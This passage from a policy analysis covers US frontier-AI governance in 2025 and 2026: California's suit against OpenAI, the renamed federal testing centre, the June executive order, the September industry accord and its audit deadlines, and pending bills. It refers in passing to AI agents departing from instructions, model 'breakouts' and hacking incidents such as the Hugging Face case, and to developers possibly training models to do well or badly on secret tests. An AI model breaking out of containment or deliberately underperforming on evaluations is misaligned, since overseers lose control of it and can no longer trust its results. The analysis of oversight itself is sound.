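OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is shared. They do less to answer the claim about misleading statements, because that claim depends on what OpenAI told the public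 about its own tests.

That claim comes closest to enforcing a voluntary promise. As in the SolarWinds case, its success may depend on how specific the company's assurances were. A judge can compare the facts with a statement that tests took place in an isolated environment under constant supervision.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own rules only if they are part of its published framework, and an internal rule about how to run a test might not be. Even if it were, Bonta could have obtained only a fine under that law. Under the older laws, he is asking a judge to impose penalties, order changes to OpenAI's testing, and make the company surrender profits from the alleged misconduct.

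## Voluntary federal testing and the White House AI accord, 2025 to December 2026

On 3 June 2025, a month before Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 in California, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the federal government's AI testing office would drop the word "safety" from its name. The US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had created the institute inside NIST, the technical agency that wrote the voluntary cybersecurity framework. The institute had no power over AI companies and could test their models only if they agreed.

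### The renamed institute

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the office he was criticizing had no power to limit anyone. The centre's duties included helping industry write voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and testing models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess AI from rival countries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

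Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

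Testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as how well it refuses. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their agreements in August 2024, under the old name, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. Companies therefore signed under both names, but models had become much more capable in between, so the later agreements are weak evidence of whether "standards" attracts more companies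 than "safety".

Carvao's worry about public accountability looks stronger. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre's officials had recently begun giving informal reports to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

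The centre still makes some of its work public. On 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for example in making a weapon. In October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). These publications explain how to test models but don't tell the public how any particular company's model performed.

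### The June 2026 executive order

In spring 2026 new models could find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and the White House began planning a more formal review of such models before release. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The President was due to sign an order on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but he pulled out that day.

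*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly the same as the May draft. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) confirms both figures. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called this the only substantive difference, though the lobbying firm BGR noted that the signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation.

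According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought there was still a general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. He concluded that Sacks might have won on timing but had lost the larger dispute. The May and June versions both called the review voluntary and ruled out licensing, so that wording had not been enough to satisfy the objectors in May. The June version gave them a shorter review.

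For the review, the government first develops a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for trade secrets and security. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" together for early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

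The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government the full period, a chosen bank or power company could start using it to look for flaws in its own systems on 31 March. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before everyone else.

King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing is narrower than that denial. In the Federal Register text, it limits only what officials may do under one section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and a third prevents companies from using the order to enforce any rights in court. The Commerce Department could therefore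 restrict two Anthropic models through export controls ten days later without contradicting the disclaimer.

Lawyers advised clients to take the voluntary review seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider leaving time for it in their release schedules. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions, and noted that a classified threshold lets officials widen the review's scope without telling the public. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but also the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

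Critics attacked the order from opposite directions. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, while the libertarian writer Adam Thierer called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Both could be right, because companies may feel unable to refuse the government access, but the order doesn't require anyone to delay releasing a model if the government finds a serious danger.

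### The unpublished framework

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions that were still open, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was really voluntary. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

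The official gave no details of the framework's contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the testing metrics were also secret. In September the White House still had not published the document (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

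Little is known about who takes part. The five companies with testing agreements at the renamed institute are obvious candidates, but those agreements are separate from the framework and mostly predate it. The review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch. This would be a significant gap, because anyone can download and run these models, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them.

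There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published test of hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But a list of participants wouldn't help attackers. NIST developed its cybersecurity framework in open workshops and published it, so customers, insurers and state legislators could build on it. They can't do that with a framework they haven't read. The public also can't find out whether a company that agreed to the review went through with it.

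### The accord of 29 September

By September, after the Hugging Face incident and similar breakouts, some industry leaders were calling for slower development. On 29 September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met executives at the White House. Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

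Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
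3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Companies have long used a similar structure to check their financial accounts. As Rugaber and colleagues point out, some of the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The 2023 White House commitments, for example, included testing by outside experts. The board committee is a more useful addition, because directors who receive an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

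Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both signed the 2023 commitments and Microsoft has a federal testing agreement. No foreign developer signed it. xAI signed the accord, although it had not made the 2023 commitments.

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", while Johnson called it a "statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies can police each other when one of them controls something the others need, as Google controlled Chrome, where Symantec's certificates had to work. Nvidia might have similar power over the other signatories through its chips, but using it would mean punishing its own customers.

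Trump also said the authorities would catch people who misused the models. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the FTC enforces deception law. The accord's promise of "robust" controls is probably too vague to support a deception case, as some of SolarWinds' claims were, but a false announcement that a company had hired an independent auditor would be easy to disprove.

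### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates and named no overseer. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

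The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This sounds more like regulation than the accord does, although the warning did not specify a penalty.

On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories and agreed on the first deadlines. The White House published them that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

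| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

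The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Still, the dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. In early January a journalist will be able to ask six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal would be informative.

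### What the auditors will audit

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. No date has been set for the auditor to finish its work. The board committee will receive the auditor's reports, but the published commitments don't require the auditor to make its findings public.

The audit's scope is also limited. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's controls are supposed to alert staff within 24 hours when a test model connects to an outside computer. An auditor could confirm that the alerts arrive on time, but the accord doesn't clearly make it the auditor's job to judge whether 24 hours is too slow for a model that can break into a network in minutes. Auditors of online platforms face the same problem, as do auditors of AI companies' state-mandated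 frameworks.

The January standards could help if they set a meaningful minimum, but the White House calls them "internal," which suggests that each company will write its own. Companies will also have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor that helped write the standards during that month would then be judging its own work.

The accord describes the auditor as independent but does not specify what would disqualify one. A company could choose a firm that also sells it consulting services, or one that depends on it for most of its income. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the accord, observed that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If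 AI companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, a critical auditor would have less reason to fear losing a client.

### For and against self-policing

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Among the executives who signed it, Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Huang said innovation and safety do not conflict. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them.

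The best argument for the accord is probably speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, all six will have an outside auditor within about three months of signing, while Illinois's mandatory audits don't start until 2028. If somebody publishes the results, a voluntary audit can also show what auditors are able to check before legislators write a law about it.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the accord is the wrong kind of measure. He told reporters that the harms of AI can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change to the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was also sceptical of relying on self-policing. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expects such attacks to have greater consequences as models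 improve. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

A report in *The New York Times* on the day of the accord gave Pascal's argument some support. As Duball summarises it, OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident and had pressed for faster testing. The second layer of the accord depends on an internal team that can make the company fix problems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had seen a problem but lacked the power to slow the company down. A board committee might give them that power, but its members would still be directors of a company competing with the other five.

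OpenAI has sometimes held back voluntarily. The day before the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. Such restraint is useful, but outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI had similar concerns and went ahead anyway.

### Bills in Congress and Amodei's proposal

Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Johnson told reporters that the technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Trump said the same day that the government would not limit AI's development.

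Congress had several AI proposals to consider. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from early June that would have created a federal framework for AI and temporarily overridden some state laws. On the day of the accord, opponents blocked another bill, which contained mandatory rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

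Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, the kind of licensing the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, the accord would remain the main federal measure for a long time.

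One of the accord's signatories has also asked for binding rules. In November Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

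A law would impose that wait on Anthropic's competitors too, which the company's own promise to pause could not do. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain if smaller rivals struggled with the cost of compliance, but it would also be making a large concession by giving officials the power to stop its own training runs.

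### Has the accord delayed a law?

The accord has probably made it easier for opponents of legislation to ask for more time. They can point to the companies' January deadlines, then to the task force's work in February. Johnson, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote in the House, helped announce the accord and said it would provide oversight and transparency. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, Trump's promise not to limit AI lowers the chance of a mandate, which gives companies less reason to do more than the accord's vague minimum.

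However, Congress had failed to agree on a law before the accord, and Trump already opposed one. Members of Congress still proposed strong bills afterwards, and Amodei still called for one. The accord's text also leaves room for legislation, and a future sponsor could turn the four layers into legal duties and cite six companies' signatures as evidence that the layers are workable. There is no sign yet that the accord has made a law more or less likely.

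A rise or fall in support for regulation in 2027 won't by itself show the accord's effect, because other changes could also explain it. The hacking incidents increased the pressure for both voluntary and mandatory measures, and the November elections changed the membership of Congress. Bills that don't pass by early January will expire and need new sponsors to reintroduce them.

Individual decisions would be better evidence. If members who supported a mandate before 29 September withdraw their support and cite the accord, it has probably caused delay. The accord has probably helped if they copy its audit and board requirements into bills and the signatories' lobbyists support those provisions. The lobbyists' private positions would be stronger evidence than the executives' public ones, since a company can praise regulation in general and oppose every bill.

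Comparing the signatories with Microsoft and Amazon gives a rough measure of the accord's effect on companies. If those two also hire outside auditors and set up board committees by early 2027, the signatories might well have done so anyway. If only the signatories do, the accord deserves more of the credit, although companies already planning these steps would have been more willing to sign. A missed deadline would be the clearest test of political will. If a company has no auditor in January and Congress responds with hearings or a bill, the accord will have given legislators a public failure to act on. Companies will learn that the deadlines are optional too if the White House simply sets a new date.
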